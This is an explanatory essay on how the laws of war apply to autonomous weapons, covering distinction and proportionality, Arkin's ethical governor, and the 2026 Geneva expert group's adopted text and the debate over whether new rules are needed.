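# Rules for Autonomous Weapons in the Laws of War, and Whether Machines Can Be Controlled by Them

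## The laws of war, autonomous weapons, and the idea of building the law into the machine

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, limits how people may fight an armed conflict and protects those who are not fighting or have stopped. It binds every side equally, whoever started the war. A separate body of law governs whether a state may go to war at all, so a soldier who joins in a massacre commits a war crime even if his country went to war lawfully.

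For over a decade, states have been discussing in Geneva whether the laws of war need rules for autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. Alongside the diplomats, a smaller number of engineers and philosophers have studied whether those laws could be built into the weapons as limits on what they can do.

### The main rules, and one attack

IHL is spread across several treaties and customary law. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has accepted, protect wounded and sick soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. Most of the written rules on choosing and attacking targets are in Protocol I, the first of two Additional Protocols that states adopted in 1977. The United States signed Protocol I but never ratified it. Customary law still binds states that have not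 ratified the protocol. Its rules form when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and they include the core of the targeting rules. Other treaties cover particular weapons, such as chemical weapons or anti-personnel mines. One of them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes as restricting or banning weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The Geneva talks take place under this convention.

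Suppose a drone crew watches a truck loaded with rockets pull up outside a bakery in a small town. A soldier sits at the wheel, and a dozen people are queuing for bread.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The truck and the soldier are lawful targets, but the bakery and its customers are not. If the crew cannot tell whether someone is a civilian, Protocol I requires them to treat that person as one.

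The queue does not by itself rule out a strike on the truck. Under the rule of proportionality, the commander must weigh the civilian harm he expects against the concrete military advantage he anticipates from destroying the rockets, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Neither treaty nor customary law sets a numerical threshold for "excessive". Whether the attack is proportionate depends on what he could reasonably have expected beforehand, not on how many civilians it actually kills.

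The crew must also take feasible precautions to check that the truck carries rockets and to reduce the harm, even where it would not be excessive. These precautions include waiting until the truck has left town, using a smaller warhead, and giving a warning if circumstances permit.

Suppose the strike wrecks the truck, and the driver crawls out badly hurt or stands up with his hands raised. He was a lawful target a minute ago, and he is still in the same place and wearing the same uniform, but it is now unlawful to attack him unless he fights on or tries to escape.

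Under the Martens clause, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty deals with a case. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and Protocol I repeats it. Lawyers disagree on whether it can forbid a weapon on its own or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The clause is relevant to autonomous weapons because no treaty in force deals with them by name.

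The drone crew will also have rules of engagement, which are their military's orders on when and how they may use force in this mission. These orders can be stricter than the law but must not permit what it forbids. For example, a headquarters that wants to keep the townspeople's support could ban every strike within 200 metres of a shop during the day, then lift the ban the following week.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

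The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold much the same view. The definition that government experts agreed in Geneva in 2026 is similar. The standard view does not require artificial intelligence, and the American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. By this standard, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time, and Lundgren and Wood's examples include missile interceptors, missiles that home in on enemy radar, and even landmines.

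Governments have reasons to prefer narrower definitions. British doctrine in 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which let the Ministry of Defence say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition built to produce that answer has little other use. They seem right, at least when the purpose is to decide which existing weapons need rules.

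The US Navy's Phalanx is the standard example of such a weapon in service. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, describe it as a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, mounted on a ship's deck to shoot down missiles that get past the other defences. Its computer searches for targets, tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether it has hit. At sea, with a missile seconds away, distinction is hardly a problem. The US Army used a land version in Iraq against rockets and mortar rounds, and this raised the worry that fragments of what the gun destroyed might fall on civilians.

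The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the zone between the two Koreas, is a harder case because its targets are people. It can detect a person by starlight and fire either on a soldier's command or automatically. According to Lin and colleagues, it does not need to tell friend from foe because anyone who enters the zone counts as an enemy. That assumption simplifies the engineering but skips the legal question of whether the person may be attacked. Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, and the law protects a defector walking south with his hands up.

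Military writers often sort weapons by the human's role. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses the usual terms. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts, as with a pistol. With a human "on the loop", the machine does part of the work and a person can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the machine selects and engages targets by itself. The last two differ only by degree. Someone can always switch off a sentry gun, a Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, but events often move too fast for anyone to know when to do so.

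Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. It may sift drone video, phone records and satellite images and suggest a building or a name, but a person then decides whether to attack and somebody fires a separate weapon. In the bakery case, it would flag the truck and leave the rest to the crew, who would owe all the duties set out above. In practice, an officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds has hardly selected anything, but the software still isn't an autonomous weapon because the definition requires it to select and engage targets itself.

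### Rules for people and rules in machines

"Rules for autonomous weapons" can mean two things. A lawyer usually means the duties that a state, commander or operator has when using the weapon. Protocol I, for example, addresses its main precautions to the people "who plan or decide upon an attack". An engineer may mean instructions in the weapon's software that stop it from firing under certain conditions.

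A legal duty can be vague and still work, because a commander interprets it and a court can later ask whether a reasonable commander would have done the same. An instruction to a machine has to be something the machine can compute from its sensors and stored data. It is easy to program a weapon not to fire within 200 metres of given coordinates. Programming it not to fire if the expected civilian harm would be excessive is harder, because somebody must first decide how to measure the harm and the military advantage, and at what point the harm becomes excessive.

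A machine also fails differently from a commander. A commander can understand his duty, break it, and stand trial, but a machine that fires on an ambulance has not broken a duty. Its instructions were wrong, its sensors misidentified the ambulance, or a component failed, and any search for someone answerable leads back to people.

The law has occasionally regulated how a weapon's mechanism must work. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. States owe that duty, and a device inside the mine carries it out. But the drafters could specify a time limit, one hour, and a result that a device could produce.

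### Arkin's proposal

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed deriving the instructions from the duties on a much larger scale. He took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The project surveyed what soldiers, roboticists and policymakers thought of lethal robots in its first year, worked on design in the second, and was to build and test a proof of concept in the third.

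The design appeared in 2007 in a 117-page technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. Its abstract, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), describes a control and reasoning system to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of the 2009 book that grew out of the project, Park explains that a robot's software maps what its sensors detect onto actions such as moving away or shooting, and that Arkin adds constraints, drawn from the law and the mission's orders, to remove the forbidden actions. The robot may use lethal force only if the rules of engagement oblige it to engage and no law of war forbids it. If the orders don't cover a situation, the robot does not fire. A component called the ethical governor checks this just before the weapon would fire.

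In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin aims for a robot that follows the law better than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances, not a faultless one. Much of his case rests on how badly soldiers can behave. He cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Arkin argues that a robot feels no anger or fear and need not shoot first to save itself. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person under stress, who tends to see what he already expects.

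The survey gives good reason to think that soldiers break the rules, but no reason to think that a machine would apply them correctly. Anger and contempt explain deliberate abuse by soldiers, whereas a robot is more likely to kill a civilian because it mistook him for a fighter. Arkin acknowledged how much was missing. His list of "daunting problems" begins with converting international protocols into a form that a machine can use and reason with in real time, and it also includes better recognition of combatants. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes the report's conclusions, in which Arkin calls the work very preliminary and subject to major revision.

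Some lawyers doubted that the laws of war could be converted into code at all. Park's synopsis includes comments from two specialists in human rights law, Philip Alston and Sarah Knuckey. Alston found reducing these laws to programmable formulae far more problematic than Arkin's work suggested. Knuckey thought the research path-breaking but pointed out that lawyers had just spent a decade in heated debate over what distinction means and when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. If the driver of the rocket truck had been a hired civilian, lawyers might well have disagreed about whether he was taking a direct part, and a programmer would have had to choose one answer.

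### The 2008 report on military robots

Lin, Bekey and Abney, of California Polytechnic State University, wrote their study for the US Office of Naval Research, and the university made it public in February 2009 (Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, 2009). They adopted Arkin's standard, that a robot should do better than soldiers, and remarked that this may sadly be a low hurdle.

Lin and colleagues start from the problem that nobody can write a specification for moral behaviour in general. In their view, robots that follow fixed ethical principles go wrong in situations the programmers did not foresee, while robots that learn good conduct from experience have nothing to guide them when the situation is new. They favour a mixture of the two approaches, but think it beyond the software of the day. Armed forces, however, already work under a written code. Early robots would also have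 narrow jobs, such as patrolling a border, so their designers would need only the rules that apply to the job. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a substitute for a full morality, with new rules of engagement for each mission. They would let a robot learn better ways to reach its goals, but never let that learning overwrite the legal rules.

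They are less consistent about whether the law is clear enough for this. In recommending the stand-in, they write that the laws of war and rules of engagement "make clear what actions are legal and illegal for robots". Elsewhere they concede that people often dispute the correct reading of the law in a given situation, and that the rules allow vague or contradictory commands. Their own example supports the second view. They ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking fighter if five civilians will die, or if the strike does $10 million of unnecessary damage. They say the robot may need specific numbers, which nobody has settled.

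Their optimism about proportionality also comes from using an easier version of the rule. They define it, as just-war philosophers often do, as using no more force than the goal requires, and they can easily imagine robots doing that as well as humans. The legal test compares harm to civilians with military gain, as in the bakery example. A robot could fail that test even if it used the smallest warhead that would destroy the truck.

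Lin and colleagues say much less about changing the law. They expect that a code for robots would have to differ in some respects from a soldier's, for instance because a robot has less need to preserve itself. They also consider relaxing what they take to be a general requirement of human "eyes on target", though no treaty states it in those terms, and suggest that a well-tested recognition program might replace human eyes. In a passage on proliferation, they describe new treaties and amendments to the laws of war as the likely outcome of a race in which every country trusts itself with these weapons and distrusts the others. They propose no wording there and do not connect the amendments with the missing numbers, although a treaty is one of the few places where states could agree on any.

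## What the draft international rules would require

States have since drafted a text in Geneva, but it does not supply those numbers. It is a "set of elements" for a future instrument, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 by the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The text is not legally binding, and the group's mandate left open whether the future instrument would be. Most of the text applies existing IHL to autonomous weapons. Several provisions that would have gone further were removed from the drafts in the last days of the talks.

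Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had repeatedly revised a "rolling text" since 2024. The version of 18 December 2025 is *Rolling text* (2025), by the GGE on LAWS (the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems). When he opened the final session, in den Bosch said he had circulated a new rolling text on 5 June 2026, turned it into a draft report on 7 July, and sent out further suggestions on 11 August, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists a revised draft of 3 September. Any of the convention's 128 parties could block the report, so each draft had to satisfy both the states that wanted a treaty and those that wanted no new rules.

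### The definition

The December text follows the standard view and covers any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" by itself. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects or injures people.

The adopted definition keeps this approach but uses the words "is capable of". A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch said on the record that these words refer to what a system can do, not to its main function or intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the definition by selling a weapon as a surveillance drone that can also strike.

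He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of target and it selects which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. On this reading, the definition would exclude a missile sent against four tanks that a crew has just spotted by a river, but include a drone told to search the valley for tanks of that model. The distinction could become unclear if planners began to treat a brigade spread over 30 kilometres as one formation.

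This explanation is the chair's and is not part of the definition, but Ireland and Colombia want future talks to build on it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", a fair question given that the definition came with the chair's explanation of how to read it.

### The prohibitions

The December text had three bans on use. States must not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. They must not use autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires. They also must not direct these weapons at civilians or civilian objects. All three bans restate rules that apply to any weapon. Protocol I, for example, already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects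 as the protocol requires.

Under a fourth paragraph, states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those afterwards. This went further than the rules on targeting, which govern what people do with weapons, and was closer to the treaties that abolish a whole class of weapon.

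In den Bosch took it out on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the group that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion but did not oppose the draft over it.

The ban on weapons with unforeseeable or uncontrollable effects was also dropped before the adoption. Its removal is more surprising, because its supporters regarded it as existing law. Four days after the adoption, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the report failed to recognise an obligation derived from international humanitarian law. Leaving a rule out of a non-binding text does not repeal it, and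 Panama stated for the record that nobody could read the elements as weakening the prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. But of the three bans, this one was most relevant to software that behaves unexpectedly outside the conditions its developers tested.

States disagreed about how much of the prohibitions remained in the report. France found "clear prohibitions" in it, Brazil thought the language diluted, and Cuba regretted the elimination of prohibitions. Human Rights Watch lists restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law among the outcome's positive elements.

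### The dispute over "human control"

According to the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. In den Bosch suggested reordering the phrase to "control and human judgement" in August. Delegations argued over the change on 1 September, in a session the United Nations transcribed.

Israel supported treating "judgement" and "control" as separate concepts. Its delegate said that readers may take the combined phrase to demand continuous human control while the weapon operates. In his view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that the judgement must be human, but that human mechanisms are only one of the kinds of control that keep a weapon lawful. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front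 of it suggests that a machine could control itself. Its delegate pointed out that people limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Human Rights Watch asked states to put "human" before both words in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The practical question behind the word order was whether anyone must be able to affect the weapon after launch. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no operator could usefully intervene. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. Protocol I requires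 constant care to spare civilians. In Norway's view, this can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change, so a decision made before launch will not always be enough.

Suppose an autonomous drone is on its way to the rocket truck outside the bakery, and the queue for bread forms only after launch. Under Norway's approach, the crew need some way to act on a new assessment. Israel wanted the text to require a lawful outcome without prescribing how people reach it, and said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use. Pakistan distinguished between care and capacity, since a commander may have been diligent before launch and still have a weapon he cannot restrain.

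Norway and Pakistan have the better argument, since Protocol I already requires people to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered the most workable version of this argument. Its delegate said that international humanitarian law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A ship's gun that can fire only at incoming missiles over empty sea could meet that standard without anyone controlling it directly.

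The group adopted the phrase "control and human judgement", and people may exercise the control directly or indirectly. The chair, In den Bosch, summarised the purpose as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch reports that the scope is only international humanitarian law, but Brazil used the same phrase as In den Bosch. The United States had proposed similar wording on 1 September, and Norway took that wording to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

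Almost no one in this dispute presented human control as a new legal duty. The ICRC derived it from existing duties to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. A government that thinks its current practice is lawful can therefore accept the phrase without changing anything, unless more specific measures come with it.

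### Limits on how the weapon operates

The December text listed such measures, as things that states "should" ensure:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and due regard is given to ethics.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake by itself.
- A bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
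- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- A defined perimeter, and a restriction to "military objects".

The ICRC's delegate noted on 1 September that the draft set no maximum area or time. A weapon limited to 400 square kilometres and three days would comply as well as one limited to a hilltop for ten minutes, provided its users could still anticipate and control its effects.

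These measures add detail that IHL lacks. No general rule limits how long a weapon may run or requires an off switch, although a commander who deployed one with no limits at all would struggle to show that he had taken precautions. The ICRC described the measures as existing military practice, even for autonomous weapons already in service, and as a minimum for every such weapon. Israel called them examples of practical tools, and Canada said they were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording was a good way to reach consensus, but it leaves unclear whether a commander must set a time limit.

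The August suggestions also left out the number of engagements, on the ground that "scale of operation" covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that a weapon that needs new authorisation after, for instance, three attacks is more likely to keep doing what its commander intended.

The ban on changing mission parameters stayed in the draft almost to the end. Israel had wanted it to cover only changes that would violate IHL, because lawful updates can take place within limits people set beforehand. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still stating for the record that the paragraph allowed autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters a human had authorised. By 8 September, France and Norway were listing the ban among the provisions left out of the report, so it seems to have been removed on the final evening.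 Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

The report also left out the reference to ethics. Israel had said that combining legal and ethical assessment with the chain of command was confusing. On 8 September, no state listed deactivation among the things removed, which suggests that it remains. Norway said that the report lists only some of the measures relevant to human control. The ICRC was more critical, saying that the report restates general principles and rules without turning them into guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons.

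### Testing, review and responsibility

Other provisions apply before and between attacks. The December text called for legal reviews of new weapons, tests that include realistic simulations, training for commanders and operators, and measures against both bias in data and automation bias. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Parties to Protocol I have long been required to conduct legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, pointed this out in March 2026 and argued that a binding instrument should make the other safeguards compulsory too. It also objected to the December text's clause on modified weapons, which says states should review changes that have a "significant" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The campaign feared that the word "significant" would exempt too many changes from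 review.

The whole clause was eventually removed. The United States said that the group had not had time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The omission matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because a software update can change which objects a drone recognises as targets without changing how the drone looks.

The July draft had gone further than the December one in one respect. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, users should know what the weapon will do, the weapon should behave consistently, and investigators should be able to reconstruct what it did and why. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not see these as agreed terms under IHL. He added clarifications,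 but the words were later dropped. Brazil said afterwards that every earlier version had included reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December text contains none of the three, although it does call for people to understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects.

A weaker form of that request remains. The 3 September draft required only that people *can* understand the weapon, because In den Bosch thought understanding difficult to ensure. On 8 September he said the risk measures were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A technical manual might satisfy this requirement even if the operator has never read it, though the December text also called for training.

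The main principle on responsibility is that nobody can transfer it to a machine. States, parties to a conflict and individuals stay answerable for their decisions, as they are under existing law. The December text added practical steps, such as interfaces that operators can understand and procedures for investigating incidents. Mexico would have liked firmer provisions on accountability and traceability in the final report.

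### What changed, and what would have been new

The table tracks the main provisions that the group dropped or weakened. Its last column shows whether each provision would have restated IHL or added to it.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted text | Relation to IHL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Restates |
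| Ban on making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Adds |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | Same | "Control and human judgement" | Disputed |
| Regard for ethics | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Adds |
| Limit on the system changing its mission parameters | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Adds |
| Restriction to military objects | Yes | Dropped | Absent | Adds |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not in these words | Yes | Dropped | Adds |
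| Review of modified weapons | Significant changes | Yes | Dropped | Partly restates |

Much of the text left in the draft restates existing law. International humanitarian law governs these weapons, attackers must observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, and people remain responsible. The few additions still in it include measures against bias and a requirement that people can understand the weapon.

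Human Rights Watch blames the weakening on states including Russia and the United States. The American delegate had said on 3 September that the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear when a statement was not a legal principle. That concern explains why additions to the law came under pressure. It does not obviously explain the loss of the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects, unless states outside Protocol I were unwilling to be bound by the protocol's wording. Türkiye, which is also outside the protocol, recorded a reservation of this kind, saying it understood every "must" in the text to reflect only the obligations that each state already has.

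### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but in its August working paper it asked for two further provisions, both of which would go beyond existing IHL.

The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ban would plainly cover a sentry gun like the SGR-A1 in its automatic mode.

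The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering would be at risk, as well as civilians. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender may in effect give no quarter, meaning it leaves no survivors, which IHL forbids. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that fires at whoever approaches would be unlikely to meet that test.

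Soldiers can surrender even in places where a government could say there are no civilians, such as a fenced and mined border strip. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a machine can reliably tell that someone has stopped fighting. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on targeting people, though it was willing to leave the matter to negotiations. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, calls the need for a ban urgent.

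The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops but goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact.

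The December text had a version of this limit, but it referred to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term. The ICRC treats the two versions as the same restriction. Read literally, the December wording might also have ruled out attacks on soldiers, since people are not objects.

This restriction would rule out some attacks that are lawful today. An autonomous weapon could still attack the rocket truck outside the bakery if it is a purpose-built military launcher, subject to the rest of IHL. But if the truck is a hired delivery lorry carrying rockets, it is a military objective only because of its present use, so a person would have to select it. The driver may die in either case, because the ICRC's first proposal concerns what triggers the weapon or fits its target profile and does not forbid every attack that kills people. The restriction would also not fully solve the problem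 of surrender, because a warship that has surrendered is still a warship by nature, but the law forbids sinking it.

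## Whether the existing law is enough

The ICRC's two additions would forbid some attacks that are lawful today, and several military powers do not want that. Some of them think the law already covers everything that matters, while others would rather wait to see how the technology develops.

### Where governments stand

Russia wrote in a paper for the expert group that IHL applies fully to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for them. In a 2025 submission, it said it did not see "any convincing reasons" for new restrictions or bans. It added that existing systems are selective and accurate enough to comply with the law because they are automated.

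Russia accepts that people must control these weapons. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, explains in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that Russia thinks each state should decide what form that control takes. It therefore rejects any common standard, such as "meaningful human control".

At the September meeting that the United Nations transcribed, the United States delegate asked for further work to clarify how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons and what specific measures states should take to comply. He also wanted states to share information about their own practice voluntarily. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms at the review conference in November.

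India's delegate warned against stigmatising emerging technologies, asked that any framework leave room for legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security realities. India is less concerned with whether the law is complete. It wants the expert group to keep deliberating and to compare how governments carry out what they have agreed. Singapore said many would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but doubted it would be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it.

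Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol in November. Austria fears that without one, governments will each interpret the law differently, weakening it. According to JURIST, most participating governments also argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. This proves little, because those laws were not designed for guided missiles or cyberattacks either, and they apply to both. The ICRC argues more modestly that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It wants to ban only the most unacceptable of them.

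In 2025 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others submitted draft articles with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Articles like these can take a middle course, spelling out what the law means for autonomous weapons without claiming to add to it.

### The legal case for leaving the law alone

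*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) is the standard scholarly defence of the existing law. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, wrote it in response to a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

They accuse the critics of confusing the legality of a weapon with the legality of its use. A biological weapon is unlawful whoever the target is, whereas a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a prisoner. In their view, a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, only if every intended use would put civilians at excessive risk. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a commander could lawfully send an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers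 from civilians against a tank formation in remote desert, as long as the weapon could not stray into areas with civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher also consider the objection that a machine cannot make the judgements that proportionality and precautions require. They agree that it probably cannot for the foreseeable future, but deny that this makes the weapon unlawful. People make those judgements earlier, when they program the weapon's limits and when a commander decides to launch it in a particular place. The longer the weapon then operates without new instructions, the harder it is to defend the launch as reasonable.

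A human decision at the last moment does not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the computers on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing. The crew believed it was descending to attack them and shot it down.

All this is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal as a class, but a weaker one to proposals for specific limits, because states often restrict weapons that have some lawful uses. The fullest argument for such limits is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that first appeared in October 2025. The ICRC points out that states have long used weapons treaties to balance a weapon's military usefulness against its risks, even where the general rules would not forbid every use.

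Part of Schmitt and Thurnher's case is also out of date. They thought a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board", a claim that did not cover supervised systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome. The ICRC now counts certain loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, among the autonomous weapons already in use. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly said a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports.

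Schmitt and Thurnher also suggest that autonomous weapons might sometimes harm fewer civilians than other weapons. Russia argues, much as Arkin did, that well-designed autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law. Mako tests this against the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than the year before. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so the enemy cannot jam them and the operator can call off a strike. Russian forces have nevertheless used these drones to hunt civilians.

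That record is strong evidence against the claim that better technology leads to better compliance. It is much weaker evidence that autonomy needs new rules, because people were steering those drones and existing law already forbids what they did.

### Effects the user cannot foresee

Existing law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It also forbids using an otherwise lawful weapon in a way that makes it impossible to direct the weapon or limit its effects like this. Schmitt and Thurnher accept these rules. For example, they would call an autonomous cyberweapon unlawful in itself if its malware were likely to spread from a military network into civilian ones.

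The ICRC reads these rules more strictly. It argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It is referring to weapons that keep learning after activation, and to some swarms, whose members can together behave in ways nobody programmed. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain.

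The requirement to explain would add the most to existing law. Suppose a drone has identified tanks correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 realistic trials, but its engineers cannot say why it failed in the other ten. A commander could predict roughly how often it would be wrong, and under the general rules he could argue that this was good enough for an attack in empty desert. A treaty that required explanation might prohibit the weapon.

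A defender of the existing law could reply that gunners have always worked with probabilities. They know how widely their shells will scatter, but not where each one will land. The word "sufficiently" is also no more exact than the reasonableness test Schmitt and Thurnher would apply, so a tribunal would still have to decide how much understanding was enough.

The comparison with artillery is imperfect, because shells scatter in much the same way over one valley as over the next, whereas a trained recognition program may fail far more often when the season or the enemy's camouflage changes. Test results from one place can then mislead a commander in another. A specific rule would be most useful here if it set out what testing must cover and when it must be repeated, since a general ban on unpredictability would mostly repeat existing law.

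Existing law might still be worth repeating. The ICRC acknowledges that its recommendations rest on existing law, and that a rigorous legal review should already impose many of them. But it objects that states disagree about which limits follow from that law. In September, states could not agree to keep the ban on uncontrollable effects even in a non-binding text.

### Weapons aimed at people

Existing law protects civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders, but no general rule forbids a weapon merely because a person's presence or contact sets it off. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines bans such weapons for its parties, but only if they are munitions placed on or near the ground. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore be new law.

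The ICRC argues that new rules are needed because a person's legal status depends on things a sensor cannot reliably detect. A civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell them keeps his protection. If he steals them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a machine, a soldier laying down his rifle may also look much like one about to aim it.

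The weapon works from a target profile, a general description of what to attack that someone wrote before the battle. A profile based on uniforms would still fit the driver of the rocket truck after he raised his hands. The ICRC thinks the danger of leaving no survivors is greatest if an army releases such weapons in large numbers.

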